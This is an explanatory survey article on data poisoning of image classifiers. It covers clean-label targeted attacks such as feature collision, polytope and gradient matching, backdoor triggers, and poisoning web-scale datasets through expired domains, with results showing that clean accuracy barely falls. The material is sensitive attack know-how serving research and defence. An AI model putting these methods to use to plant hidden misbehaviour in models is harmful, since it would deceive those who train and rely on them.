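# Data poisoning of supervised classifiers: targeted, class-wide and backdoor attacks, and why overall accuracy barely falls

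## Training, poisoned data and how damage is measured

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds examples or alters existing ones so that a model trained on the data misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The first known case was a 2006 attack on software that learned to recognise computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Since then, most research has been on image classifiers.

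An attacker can often make a deep network misclassify one particular picture, or every picture that carries a small sticker, while barely changing its accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The way training works helps explain how this is possible.

### Training a classifier

A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. What it returns depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, written θ. A deep network arranges its weights in many layers and may have millions of them. To train it, someone collects N examples, each of which pairs an input x with its correct label y. A loss function ℓ then scores each prediction: close to zero when the network gives the right label with confidence, large when it confidently gives a wrong one. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss over the training set D small:

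$$\mathcal{L}(D,\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The usual search method is gradient descent. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. The trainer nudges each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats this many thousands of times. In practice each step uses a small batch B of examples instead of the whole set. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write one step as

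$$\theta_{t}=\theta_{t-1}-\frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell\big(f(x_i,\theta_{t-1}),\,y_i\big)$$

where α is the size of the step. Nothing in this formula depends on where an example came from. A poisoned example enters the sum with the same factor 1/|B| as a clean one, so all its influence has to come from the size and direction of its own gradient.

A network can be trained from scratch, starting with random weights, or fine-tuned, starting with weights already trained on other data. Fine-tuning often changes only the final classification step. The earlier layers turn each picture into a vector, which the final step classifies. The space of these vectors is the network's feature space.

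A large network can memorise its training examples, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will label new inputs correctly. The trainer therefore keeps back a test set and measures the share of its inputs that the finished model labels correctly. This share is called the clean accuracy when the test inputs are unaltered. Usually all the training data is labelled and the test set comes from the same distribution, with the same kinds of pictures in the same proportions. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) call this the single domain setting in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*. Reviewing earlier work, they write that poisoning in this setting lowers overall test accuracy only slightly, especially for deep networks.

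The damage poisoning does depends heavily on the setting. Mehra and colleagues attacked models that learn from labelled data in one domain but must work in a second, where the trainer has inputs but no labels. Adding 10% of poisoned data cut accuracy in the second domain almost to zero in some cases. Without labels from that domain, the trainer has little information to counter the attacker's misinformation.

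### What an attacker can change and what an attacker knows

Data poisoning acts during training, and its effects stay in the model wherever anyone later uses it, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*. It is easy to confuse with a better-known attack, the adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly so that an already trained model misclassifies it. An adversarial example leaves the model's weights unchanged. A backdoor attack acts at both stages, because the attacker first plants a trigger in the training data and later adds the same trigger to a test input.

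A poison is a training example that the attacker has added, or an existing one whose pixels or label the attacker has changed. It is called clean-label if a person looking at it would agree with its label, and dirty-label if the label is visibly wrong. According to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022), adding examples is the most realistic method, because changing existing ones normally means breaking into the victim's database.

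Papers mix two measures of how much poison a training set contains. The poison budget ε is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean training examples. The poisons' share of the mixed set is λ = ε/(1+ε), in the notation of *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023). The two hardly differ for small budgets. For example, adding 1,500 poisons to 50,000 clean images gives ε = 3% and λ = 2.9%. The gap is wider for large budgets. At ε = 100% there is one poison for every clean image, so λ is only 50%. However many poisons an attacker adds, λ stays below 1, and reaching 1 requires the ability to alter every training example.

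Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the training data, the network's design and the training settings. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study this case because it shows the worst a defender could face. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, though the term is used loosely. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey on which NIST modelled its own classification of poisoning, point out that most black-box poisoning relies on a surrogate model. The attacker gathers similar data, trains a similar model, builds poisons against it, and hopes they also work on the victim's. The survey also covers whether the attacker knows the test inputs beforehand, which earlier work tended to leave unstated even though some attacks fail without that knowledge.

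An attacker then has to get the poisons into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found cheap ways to do this. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption, and users download the pictures later. Some of the domains in those lists have since expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different pictures. For 60 dollars, the researchers could have taken over 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. For 1,000 dollars, they could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of each of ten datasets, including three of faces labelled with people's names. The buyer of a domain can't edit the labels, but can still create a mislabelled example by putting a new face under an old name, provided nobody checks the pictures again.

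Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind when they wrote. The real attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list targeted systems that keep retraining on incoming data. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family.

### The attacker's problem

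Suppose the attacker has settled on a budget. Which poisons should go in? The difficulty is that the attacker doesn't set the weights. The victim does, by training on the clean examples D and the poisons P together. Lu and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, treat this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes the best reply. In its general form the problem has two levels:

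$$\max_{P}\; J(\theta^{*})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta^{*}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}(D\cup P,\;\theta)$$

The condition on the right is the victim's ordinary training, and J is the attacker's objective for the finished model. For an attack on overall accuracy, J is the average loss on clean held-out examples, which the attacker wants to be high. For targeted and backdoor attacks, Cinà and colleagues define J so that the model should give the attacker's label to the chosen inputs and keep a low loss on everything else. This helps explain why overall accuracy holds up, since the attacker is trying to keep it high. If the attack wrecked the whole model, the victim would notice and throw it away. Cinà and colleagues argue that a model with spoiled accuracy would never be accepted by a victim who had paid an outside firm to train it and checked the result first.

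The formula is short, but solving it is another matter. An attacker who wants to improve a poison step by step needs to know how J changes as the poison changes, and the chain rule splits this into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta^{*}}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^{*}}{\partial P}$$

The first factor is routine to compute. The second is how far the fully trained weights would move if, for example, one pixel of one poison became a little brighter, and measuring it directly means training the network again. J can't be differentiated directly with respect to the poisons, because it is computed on the attacker's chosen test inputs and the poisons don't appear in it. For simple models such as support vector machines, which separate two classes with a single boundary, researchers could derive the second factor exactly from the mathematical conditions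 that the trained weights satisfy. For deep networks they approximate it.

Sosnin and colleagues show that finding the most damaging attack exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of changed labels grows. They wrote the tampering, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem and gave a commercial solver an hour for each attack. The model was linear, with nine input features and 100 training points, and the attacker could only flip labels. Even so, the solver could prove which flips did the most damage only when there were fewer than six. There are about 75 million ways to pick five labels out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to pick six. The random starting weights and the order of the examples were also fixed and known, an advantage no real attacker has.

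No published attack on a deep network has been proven to be the most damaging one possible. A successful attack shows that the network is vulnerable, but a failed one may only mean that better poisons exist and nobody has found them.

### Four goals and their scores

Attacks differ most in the goal that J represents. These goals fall into four groups, and a score that detects attacks in one group can completely fail to detect those in another.

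| Goal | What the attacker needs | Score that reveals it | Place in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted: one chosen, unaltered input | Some training data; the chosen input, known in advance | Attack success rate over many separate attempts | Targeted poisoning |
| Class-wide or subgroup: one class, or one recognisable part of the data | Some training data, often in proportion to the group's size; a way to tell who belongs to the group | Accuracy on that group alone | Subgroups under targeted poisoning; no entry for whole classes |
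| Backdoor: any input with the trigger | Some training data, and the power to put the trigger on test inputs | Attack success rate on triggered inputs | Backdoor poisoning |
| Indiscriminate: the whole test set | Some training data, often a large share | Clean accuracy | Availability poisoning |

The current NIST edition, by Vassilev and colleagues (March 2025), lists three kinds of data poisoning, while the table has four. It puts attacks on subgroups, or "subpopulations", under targeted poisoning. Its closest equivalent to an attack on a whole class tampers with the randomness inside the training software, which is a different method of attack. It is still worth separating attacks on classes and subgroups from attacks on single images, because they can lower average accuracy by very different amounts. The vocabulary is less settled elsewhere. Lu, Kamath and Yu used "targeted" for an attack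 on one test example in their 2022 paper and for attacks on certain classes in their 2023 paper.

The attack success rate also means slightly different things in different rows. In a targeted attack, each poisoned network shows only whether the attack worked on one chosen image, so researchers have to make new poisons and retrain the network for many images to get a rate. A backdoor attack needs only one trained network. Researchers leave out the test images that already belong to the attacker's class, add the trigger to the rest, and count how many get the attacker's label.

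A small comparison by Khan and Abusaqer (2026), *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, shows the scores diverging. They tested three classifiers simpler than deep networks, using 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). In one attack, they gave randomly chosen training images random wrong labels. In the other, they put a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of some images and relabelled these as class 0. They altered a fraction λ of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training set, which corresponds to budgets ε of about 5.3%, 11.1% and 25%.

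At the highest poisoning level, wrong labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear model, from 90.05% to 83.00% on the digits. The backdoor left it at 89.80%, yet the model classified 98.84% of the digits with the white square as class 0. The results for a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, are more telling. Random wrong labels lowered its accuracy by less than one point, and the backdoor worked every time, so its steady accuracy was a badly misleading measure of its safety. Small differences between these figures are less reliable, since each comes from one run and one test image is worth 0.05 points, but they don't affect the large contrast between the backdoor's 98.84% success rate on logistic regression and the quarter-point drop in accuracy.

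### The arithmetic of averages

Part of this gap follows from how overall accuracy is calculated. It is an average over all test images, so an attack that affects only a fraction q of them can lower it by at most q times the classifier's previous accuracy on those images.

If a network correctly classifies 95% of 10,000 test images, a targeted attack that makes it misclassify one more lowers its accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. The standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.2 points, some twenty times as much, so nobody could detect the attack from the score. An attack that makes the network misclassify all 200 images in a subgroup would lower accuracy by at most 2 points.

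Ruining one class visibly lowers overall accuracy when there are few classes. In a test set with ten classes of 1,000 images each, getting every image in one class wrong lowers overall accuracy by 10 percentage points if the network previously got them all right, and by 9.5 points if it got 95% of them right. This assumes that accuracy on the other nine classes doesn't fall. The maximum drop shrinks as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 equally sized classes, losing one entirely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points, which a victim who looks only at the total would probably miss.

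Misclassifications caused by a backdoor's trigger cannot lower accuracy on the ordinary test set, because that set contains no triggered images. A network could score 95% on the 9,000 images from classes other than the attacker's target, yet give all of them the attacker's label once the trigger is added. Planting the backdoor might also reduce accuracy on clean images, but the arithmetic does not require it to.

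This explains much of why overall accuracy barely falls, and for attacks on single images it may explain nearly all of it. It can't explain the results of indiscriminate attacks, which aim to lower average accuracy itself, so every error they cause counts in full. With small budgets, these attacks have still mostly lowered the accuracy of deep networks by only a few points. In the 2023 paper, Lu and colleagues ask whether attackers have not optimised their poisons well enough, or whether some barrier stops poisoned data from producing the worst weights at all.

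## How poisoned images make a network misclassify one chosen image

An attacker who controlled the labels could easily make a network misclassify one chosen picture, called the target. Suppose the target shows a fish, and the attacker wants the network to call it a dog. The attacker adds the picture to the training data with the label "dog". The network memorises it and later calls the fish a dog. But anyone who looks through the dog pictures will notice the fish. Researchers have therefore searched for clean-label poisons, which look like dogs and are labelled "dog" but have much the same effect as the mislabelled fish.

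The main methods date from 2017 to 2020, and researchers still use them as test cases. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, uses three of them as representative attacks: feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. The attacks' inventors reported the success rates below. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) later found that success varies a lot between target images.

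Some notation will help. Let x_t be the target and y_a the label the attacker wants it to get. The adversarial loss

$$A(\theta)=\ell\big(f(x_t,\theta),\,y_a\big)$$

is small when a network with weights θ confidently gives the target the attacker's label. The attacker wants the victim's training to end at weights where A is small, but can only change pixels in a few training images. Most of the papers alter existing images and report the altered share of the training set, which is λ and not ε, though the two hardly differ at shares this small.

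### Estimating the effect of one altered image

Statisticians have long used a shortcut called the influence function to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point changed. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

Training ideally ends at weights θ* where the average gradient over all N training examples is zero. Now change the pixels of one training image x by a small amount δ. The gradient of that image changes by

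$$g=\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f(x,\theta^{*}),y)\big]\,\delta$$

so the average gradient is now g/N instead of zero, and the weights have to move until it is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the training loss, which is recorded in the Hessian H, the matrix of its second derivatives. Moving the weights by Δθ changes the average gradient by about HΔθ. Balance returns when HΔθ = −g/N, which gives Δθ ≈ −H⁻¹g/N. If ℓ_t is the loss on the target with its true label, then that loss changes by

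$$\Delta \ell_t\approx-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_t(\theta^{*})^{\top}H^{-1}g$$

The attacker wants to raise ℓ_t. With only two classes, raising it far enough makes the network give the other label. The factor in the chain rule that takes the most computation is the response of the trained weights to a changed pixel, and the formula estimates it without retraining the network. The factor H⁻¹ also shows where a model is vulnerable. In directions where the training data barely constrain the weights, the curvature is low, so a small change to the training data moves the weights a long way.

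For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never build it. They approximate the single vector H⁻¹∇ℓ_t using only products of H with vectors, then reuse it for every training image.

The researchers took Inception v3, a network already trained on ImageNet photographs, and froze every layer except the last. They trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. The network classified 591 of 600 test pictures correctly, and each of the 591 became a target in turn. The attack takes an ordinary training picture and uses a formula to find which way to change each pixel so that the target's loss rises. It changes the pixels slightly, retrains the last layer, and repeats the process up to 100 times. Altering one of the 1,800 training pictures, or 0.06%, flipped the prediction for 335 targets (57%). Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten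 flipped all but one.

The changes were so small that each altered picture still had the same 8-bit representation as the original, so saving it in an ordinary image file, which stores 256 brightness levels per colour, would round them away. The experiment shows how sensitive a prediction can be to one training picture, but an attacker who posts pictures online would need larger changes. Inside the network, the experiment's tiny changes moved the picture's feature vector about as far as the average distance between a training picture and the centre of its class.

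The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. This is reasonable when only the last layer trains, because the problem is then logistic regression on fixed features, but it does not hold for a whole deep network. Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a small network with 2,616 weights that had not finished training. The predicted effects of removing single examples still correlated with the real ones at 0.86, though this experiment did not test the attack itself. They also expected the attack to get harder as the training set grows.

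### Colliding with the target in feature space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, exploited the gap between pixels and features directly. Their attacker picks a base image x_b, say a dog, and looks for a picture that resembles the dog in its pixels and the target fish in its features. With φ(x) for the feature vector of picture x, the poison is

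$$x_p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

The first term brings the poison's features close to the target's, which is why the method is called feature collision. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to the dog's, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm starts from the dog picture and repeatedly takes a gradient step that brings the features closer to the target's, then mixes a little of the original dog back in. The attacker has to know the weights that compute φ but needs no access to the victim's training data. Knowing the weights is plausible when the victim builds on a well-known public network, as many do.

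The researchers used the same dog-and-fish task, again training only the last layer of Inception v3. They added one poisoned picture to the 1,800 clean ones (ε = 0.06%) and repeated the attack for each of 1,099 test pictures. Every attack succeeded, and the median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. The success rate was still 100% when they limited the change in each pixel value to at most 2 out of 255, a change that an ordinary image file can store.

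Clean accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 points at most. On 1,099 pictures, 0.2 points is about two extra mistakes, one of which can be the target itself.

Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting a 100% success rate in general, because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit. With more weights than examples, some setting of the weights fits every example exactly as long as no two pictures are identical, so training can always fit the poison too. They also reached 100% with cats as a third class, for 100 randomly chosen targets, but that layer also had more weights than examples.

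### How one point moves the boundary

A small made-up example shows why fitting the poison also makes the network misclassify the target. Suppose the frozen layers turn each picture into two numbers, u and v, and the last step separates the two classes of training pictures with the straight line that leaves the widest margin. Three fish are on the left, at u = −2, and three dogs are on the right, at u = 2, so the best line is the vertical one, u = 0. The target is an unusual fish at (−1, 1.8), on the fish side of the line.

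The attacker now adds a picture that looks like a dog, carries the label "dog", and has features (−1, 2), very close to the target's. The old line classifies this picture as a fish, so training has to find a new line. The line with the widest margin is now u + v = 0, the old line turned by 45 degrees. In the table, a negative score means "fish" and a positive score means "dog".

| Picture | Features (u, v) | Score before: u | Score after: u + v |
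|---|---|---|---|
| Training fish | (−2, −1) | −2 | −3 |
| Training fish | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| Training fish | (−2, 1) | −2 | −1 |
| Training dog | (2, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| Training dog | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Training dog | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Poison, labelled "dog" | (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| Target, a fish | (−1, 1.8) | −1 | 0.8 |

All six clean training pictures stay on the correct side of the new line, but the target is now on the wrong side. Training doesn't correct this because the target isn't in the training set, so misclassifying it doesn't add to the training loss. Other pictures change label only if they lie in one of the two wedges between the old and new lines. The wedges cover a quarter of the plane, but the ordinary fish and dogs lie outside them.

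Shafahi and colleagues measured the same rotation in the real network and found that one poison image turned the boundary by 23 degrees on average. If pictures lay evenly in all directions around the boundary, that turn would move 23/180 of them, or about 13%, to the other side. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, so the wedges between the old and new boundaries must have contained almost no pictures. Unusual targets are easier to attack for a related reason, since few training pictures lie near them to keep the boundary from moving.

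### What changes when every layer trains

Feature collision assumes that φ stays fixed, but Shafahi and colleagues also tested it on a small network whose layers all kept training. They fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images in ten classes with 50,000 for training, starting from weights already trained on clean data.

A single poison now failed. It had started out on top of the target in feature space because of flaws in how the early layers extract features. Training on the poison with its correct label changed those layers and repaired the flaws, but hardly moved the final boundary. The poison's feature vector moved back among the other images of its class, while the target's stayed where it was.

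To prevent this separation, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target, at up to 30% opacity, into each base image before optimising it. They also used many different base images, so that the network could not learn one feature that separated all the poisons from the target. With 50 poisons (ε = 0.1%), about 60% of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. Unlike in the two-dimensional example, the boundary stayed in place, and training moved the target across it along with the poisons.

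The attack made the network classify a target aeroplane as a frog 53% of the time for random targets, and 70% of the time for the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network had classified with the least confidence. It needed optimised features, blending and varied base images to work. When every poison came from the same base image, training made the network robust to that kind of change. Blending left an aeroplane visible in some of the frog images, though a person who didn't know the target might not recognise it.

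### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also tends to fail when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. Two networks trained on the same pictures compute different features, so a poison whose features match the target's in one network may have features far from the target's in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack called Convex Polytope, which places several poisons around the target in feature space, rather than on it, so that the target lies inside the shape they span.

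This works because of a simple property of linear classifiers. The last step prefers one class to another when a linear score s(φ) = w·φ + b is positive. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the features of k poisons x_1, …, x_k, with weights c_j that are not negative and add up to 1. Then

$$s\big(\phi(x_t)\big)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,s\big(\phi(x_j)\big)$$

If the classifier labels every poison correctly, each score on the right-hand side is positive, and so is their average. The target must therefore get the same label as the poisons. Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the target lies outside the shape, some linear classifier gives all the poisons one label and the target another.

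The attacker trains m surrogate networks with feature maps φ_1, …, φ_m and solves

$$\min_{\{x_j\},\{c_{ij}\}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_i(x_t)-\sum_{j}c_{ij}\,\phi_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(x_t)\|^2}$$

while keeping each poison close to its base image. The denominator stops any one surrogate from dominating the sum. In each round, the algorithm finds the best weights c_ij for the current poisons, takes one gradient step on the pixels, and clips any pixel that has changed too much. It also switches off random parts of the surrogates in each round (a technique called dropout), which imitates a larger collection of networks.

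In the experiment, the victim started with a network trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and retrained its last layer on 500 others, including five poisoned ships. The poisons made up only 1% of the 500 pictures but 10% of the 50 ships. The attacker tried to get one particular frog classified as a ship, and repeated the attempt with 50 different frogs. Feature collision, adapted to use the same surrogates, never succeeded more than 50% of the time on any of the eight victim networks. Convex Polytope came close to 50% or exceeded it on most of them. Retraining on the poisoned set only slightly lowered accuracy on clean pictures, compared with retraining on 500 clean pictures.

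When the victim retrained all layers, the success rate fell almost to zero. Surrounding the target in several layers at once brought the rate back above 60%, at least for victims whose design was among the surrogates. GoogLeNet, whose design differed most from the surrogates', remained very hard to attack.

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) identified a flaw in this objective. It reaches its minimum as soon as the target is inside the shape, so nothing pushes the target further in and it ends up near the edge. A slight difference between the surrogate and the victim can then put it outside again. The paper's attack sets every weight c_ij to 1/k, so the average of the poisons' features has to match the target's. This puts the target at the centre and avoids computing the weights, which had taken up most of the attack's running time.

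With ten poisons among the 500 pictures, this raised success from 51.25% to 57.75% and cut the computing time from 603 minutes to 7. The improvement was larger when the victim retrained all layers, and a slightly more elaborate version of the attack then beat Convex Polytope by 26.75 points on average. Success also rose with the number of poisons, from 28% with three to 42.5% with five. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, to 91.92% with three poisons and 91.60% with ten.

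The attack failed mainly because some targets were close in feature space to ordinary frogs in the victim's clean data, which kept the network classifying those targets correctly. These frogs also caused the network to label a few of the poisons, which were altered ships, as frogs. Changing the poisons' pixels more strongly did not help much, but adding poisons did, presumably because they could then outnumber the nearby frogs. The attacker's knowledge also mattered, with a success rate of only 20% to 25% when the surrogates had trained on none of the pictures used to pre-train the victim's network.

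These attacks target one exact image, but a real object looks different in every photograph. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore also matched the poisons to the average features of five views of the same car. Without any extra poisons, this made the network misclassify about half of the views that the attack had not used, more than 16 percentage points above the rate when targeting a single view.

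### Looking a few training steps ahead

Feature collision and both polytope attacks start from a trained feature extractor. A victim who trains from scratch has no useful features at first for the poisons to collide in. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, went back to the attacker's two-level problem. They approximated the whole of training by only two steps. Starting from the current weights θ₀ of a surrogate, they compute

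$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(D\cup P,\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(D\cup P,\theta_1)$$

and then adjust the poisons to make the adversarial loss after those two steps smaller:

$$P\leftarrow P-\eta\,\nabla_P A(\theta_2)$$

With only two steps, the chain rule can follow the poisons' effect on the weights all the way back to each pixel.

Poisons made this way on a single surrogate are ineffective because they suit only that surrogate at that point in its training. The victim starts from random weights and is trained on its examples in random order, so the poisons have to work on networks with many different weights. Huang and colleagues averaged A over 24 partly trained surrogates, each trained for a different number of passes through the data. After each update of the poisons, every surrogate trained for one more pass through the clean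 data. After a fixed number of passes, a surrogate restarted from new random weights. In one test, the restarts alone raised success from 51% to 60%.

Two training steps are too few to make the network misclassify the target image, and the average adversarial loss during construction never fell low enough for that. The poisons shift the weights only slightly, but the victim's training repeats that shift thousands of times. Looking up to nine training steps ahead worked no better than looking two ahead.

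MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack shown to work on deep networks trained from scratch. The researchers altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set (500 images), changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 and shifting colours slightly. Between 40% and 90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the network's design and the pair of classes. Each rate came from ten targets, with six newly trained networks per target. Feature collision failed in every attempt. Clean accuracy barely changed until the poisoned share reached 10%. When the victim only fine-tuned an existing network, about 25 poisoned images in 50,000 (0.05%) were enough for a 100% success rate.

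Unlike the earlier poisons, these were not near the target in feature space, so a defence that looks for poisons there may miss them. The attack can also have other goals, because A can be any loss. In one variant, altered bird pictures made the network misclassify a bird, without aiming for a particular wrong label. With 10% of the data poisoned, this worked every time, and the same method worked on aeroplanes 95% of the time.

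Success still depends partly on the random seed used in training. When the researchers trained 300 networks on the same poisoned data with different seeds, only about half misclassified the one target bird they tested. The attack was also weaker against a system whose workings were hidden. On Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on uploaded pictures, poisoning 0.5% of the data gave a success rate just above 15%. Making 500 poisons took about six hours on a graphics processor, and the time grows with the size of the dataset because each look-ahead step also trains on clean data.

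### Matching the gradient of a mislabelled picture

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, removed most of this cost by returning to the crude attack that adds the target itself with the wrong label. That picture would influence training only through its gradient, ∇A(θ). If correctly labelled poisons can produce a gradient in the same direction, the mislabelled picture is unnecessary. The attacker therefore takes one trained network, keeps its weights θ fixed, and alters the poisons to minimise

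$$B(P,\theta)=1-\frac{\big\langle \nabla A(\theta),\;G_P(\theta)\big\rangle}{\|\nabla A(\theta)\|\,\|G_P(\theta)\|},\qquad G_P(\theta)=\sum_{x\in P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(x,\theta),\,y_a\big)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so B is zero when they point in the same direction. B ignores the gradients' sizes, which vary too much during training to match. All the poisons come from the class whose label the attacker wants, so y_a is also their correct label. Unlike the feature collision objective, this one involves the weights of every layer.

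The attacker picks the images to poison, gives them small random changes, and improves those changes over 250 steps. At each step, the algorithm randomly shifts and flips the poisons, as victims often do to vary their training data. It then computes B, adjusts the pixels, and cuts back any change above the limit. The attacker runs the whole procedure eight times and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest B. The steps take little compute because they don't use clean images.

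Alignment works because the victim moves the weights against the training gradient ∇𝓛. If γ is the angle between that gradient and ∇A, a small step of size α changes the adversarial loss to about

$$A(\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L})\approx A(\theta)-\alpha\,\|\nabla A(\theta)\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|\cos\gamma$$

When γ is below 90 degrees, the cosine is positive and A falls if the step is small enough, so the match doesn't have to be close. The victim is only trying to fit the training data, but each such step also brings the network closer to misclassifying the target.

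Geiping and colleagues turned this into a theorem. If the steps are small enough and the cosine stays above some fixed positive number from some point in training onwards, the gradient of A shrinks to zero. Training then approaches weights where no small adjustment would noticeably reduce A. The theorem doesn't guarantee that A is small there, or that the network misclassifies the target. It also assumes that the alignment persists as the weights change, while the attacker arranges it for only one set of weights. The evidence that it persists is experimental. When the researchers trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on poisoned data, the average cosine stayed positive to the end. With clean data it was positive early on and then turned negative, which means ordinary training was working against the attacker's goal by then.

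They compared four objectives on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training set poisoned and every network trained from scratch. Each figure is an average over ten targets, with eight networks per target.

| Attack | Small six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| MetaPoison | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.0% |

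This comparison comes from the paper that introduced one of the four attacks. It used ten targets, so the standard errors on the small network reach 13 points. But on ResNet-18, the gap between gradient matching and the two attacks based on features is far too large to be chance. The comparison also allowed larger pixel changes than MetaPoison's own tests, with limits of 16 out of 255 for ResNet-18 and mostly 32 for the small network.

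The random shifts and flips were essential. In an ablation with ResNet-18, poisons made without them succeeded every time against victims who didn't use them either, but only 32.5% of the time against victims who did. Using them to make the poisons raised success against those victims to 91.25%.

Gradient matching was also the first attack of this kind to work on a network trained from scratch on the full ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. Poisoning 0.05% of them, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, made ResNet-18 misclassify the target in 80% of cases. Computing the poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor. The researchers estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

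The figure of 0.05% understates the size of the attack, because all the poisons come from one class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so each contains about 0.1% of the photographs. To make the network classify an otter as a Labrador retriever, an attacker would have to alter about half of the Labrador photographs when poisoning 0.05% of the training set, and nearly all of them when poisoning 0.1%. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the 500 poisons were a tenth of their class.

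Attacking several unrelated targets at once leaves fewer poisoned images for each. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. The attack was also less reliable on Cloud AutoML, where Geiping and colleagues tried one target with larger pixel changes. The attacker's label ranked first in one of five runs and among the top five labels in all of them.

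The effect on clean accuracy was barely measurable. Across seven versions of the CIFAR-10 attack, networks classified 92.1% to 92.3% of the test pictures correctly when trained on clean data, and 92.0% to 92.2% when trained on poisoned data. The typical drop was about 0.1 points, or ten pictures in 10,000. In one version, the poisoned networks scored slightly higher than the clean ones.

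## How often single-image attacks succeed, and on which images

The success rates so far came from the attacks' inventors, and each group chose its own networks, training settings and target images. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested how much those choices matter. They rebuilt each attack's original experiment, then changed one condition at a time. Most of their rates come from 100 trials with randomly chosen targets, so the standard errors are at most about 5 percentage points.

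The two older attacks, Feature collision and Convex Polytope, both worked well under roughly their original conditions. Feature collision used 50 poisons against a small network that kept training on CIFAR-10, and Convex Polytope used five against a ResNet-18 whose last layer the victim retrained. The table shows how often each attack still worked after one change to those conditions.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
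|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 92% | 88% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 | 7% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 for both attacker and victim | 4% | 88% (no change) |
| Victim's network pre-trained with random shifts and flips, using Adam | 42% | 37% |
| The same, using SGD | 51% | 12% |
| Victim's network pre-trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Victim's network of a different design from the attacker's | 4% | 16% |
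| Target image mirrored at test time | 7% | 40% |

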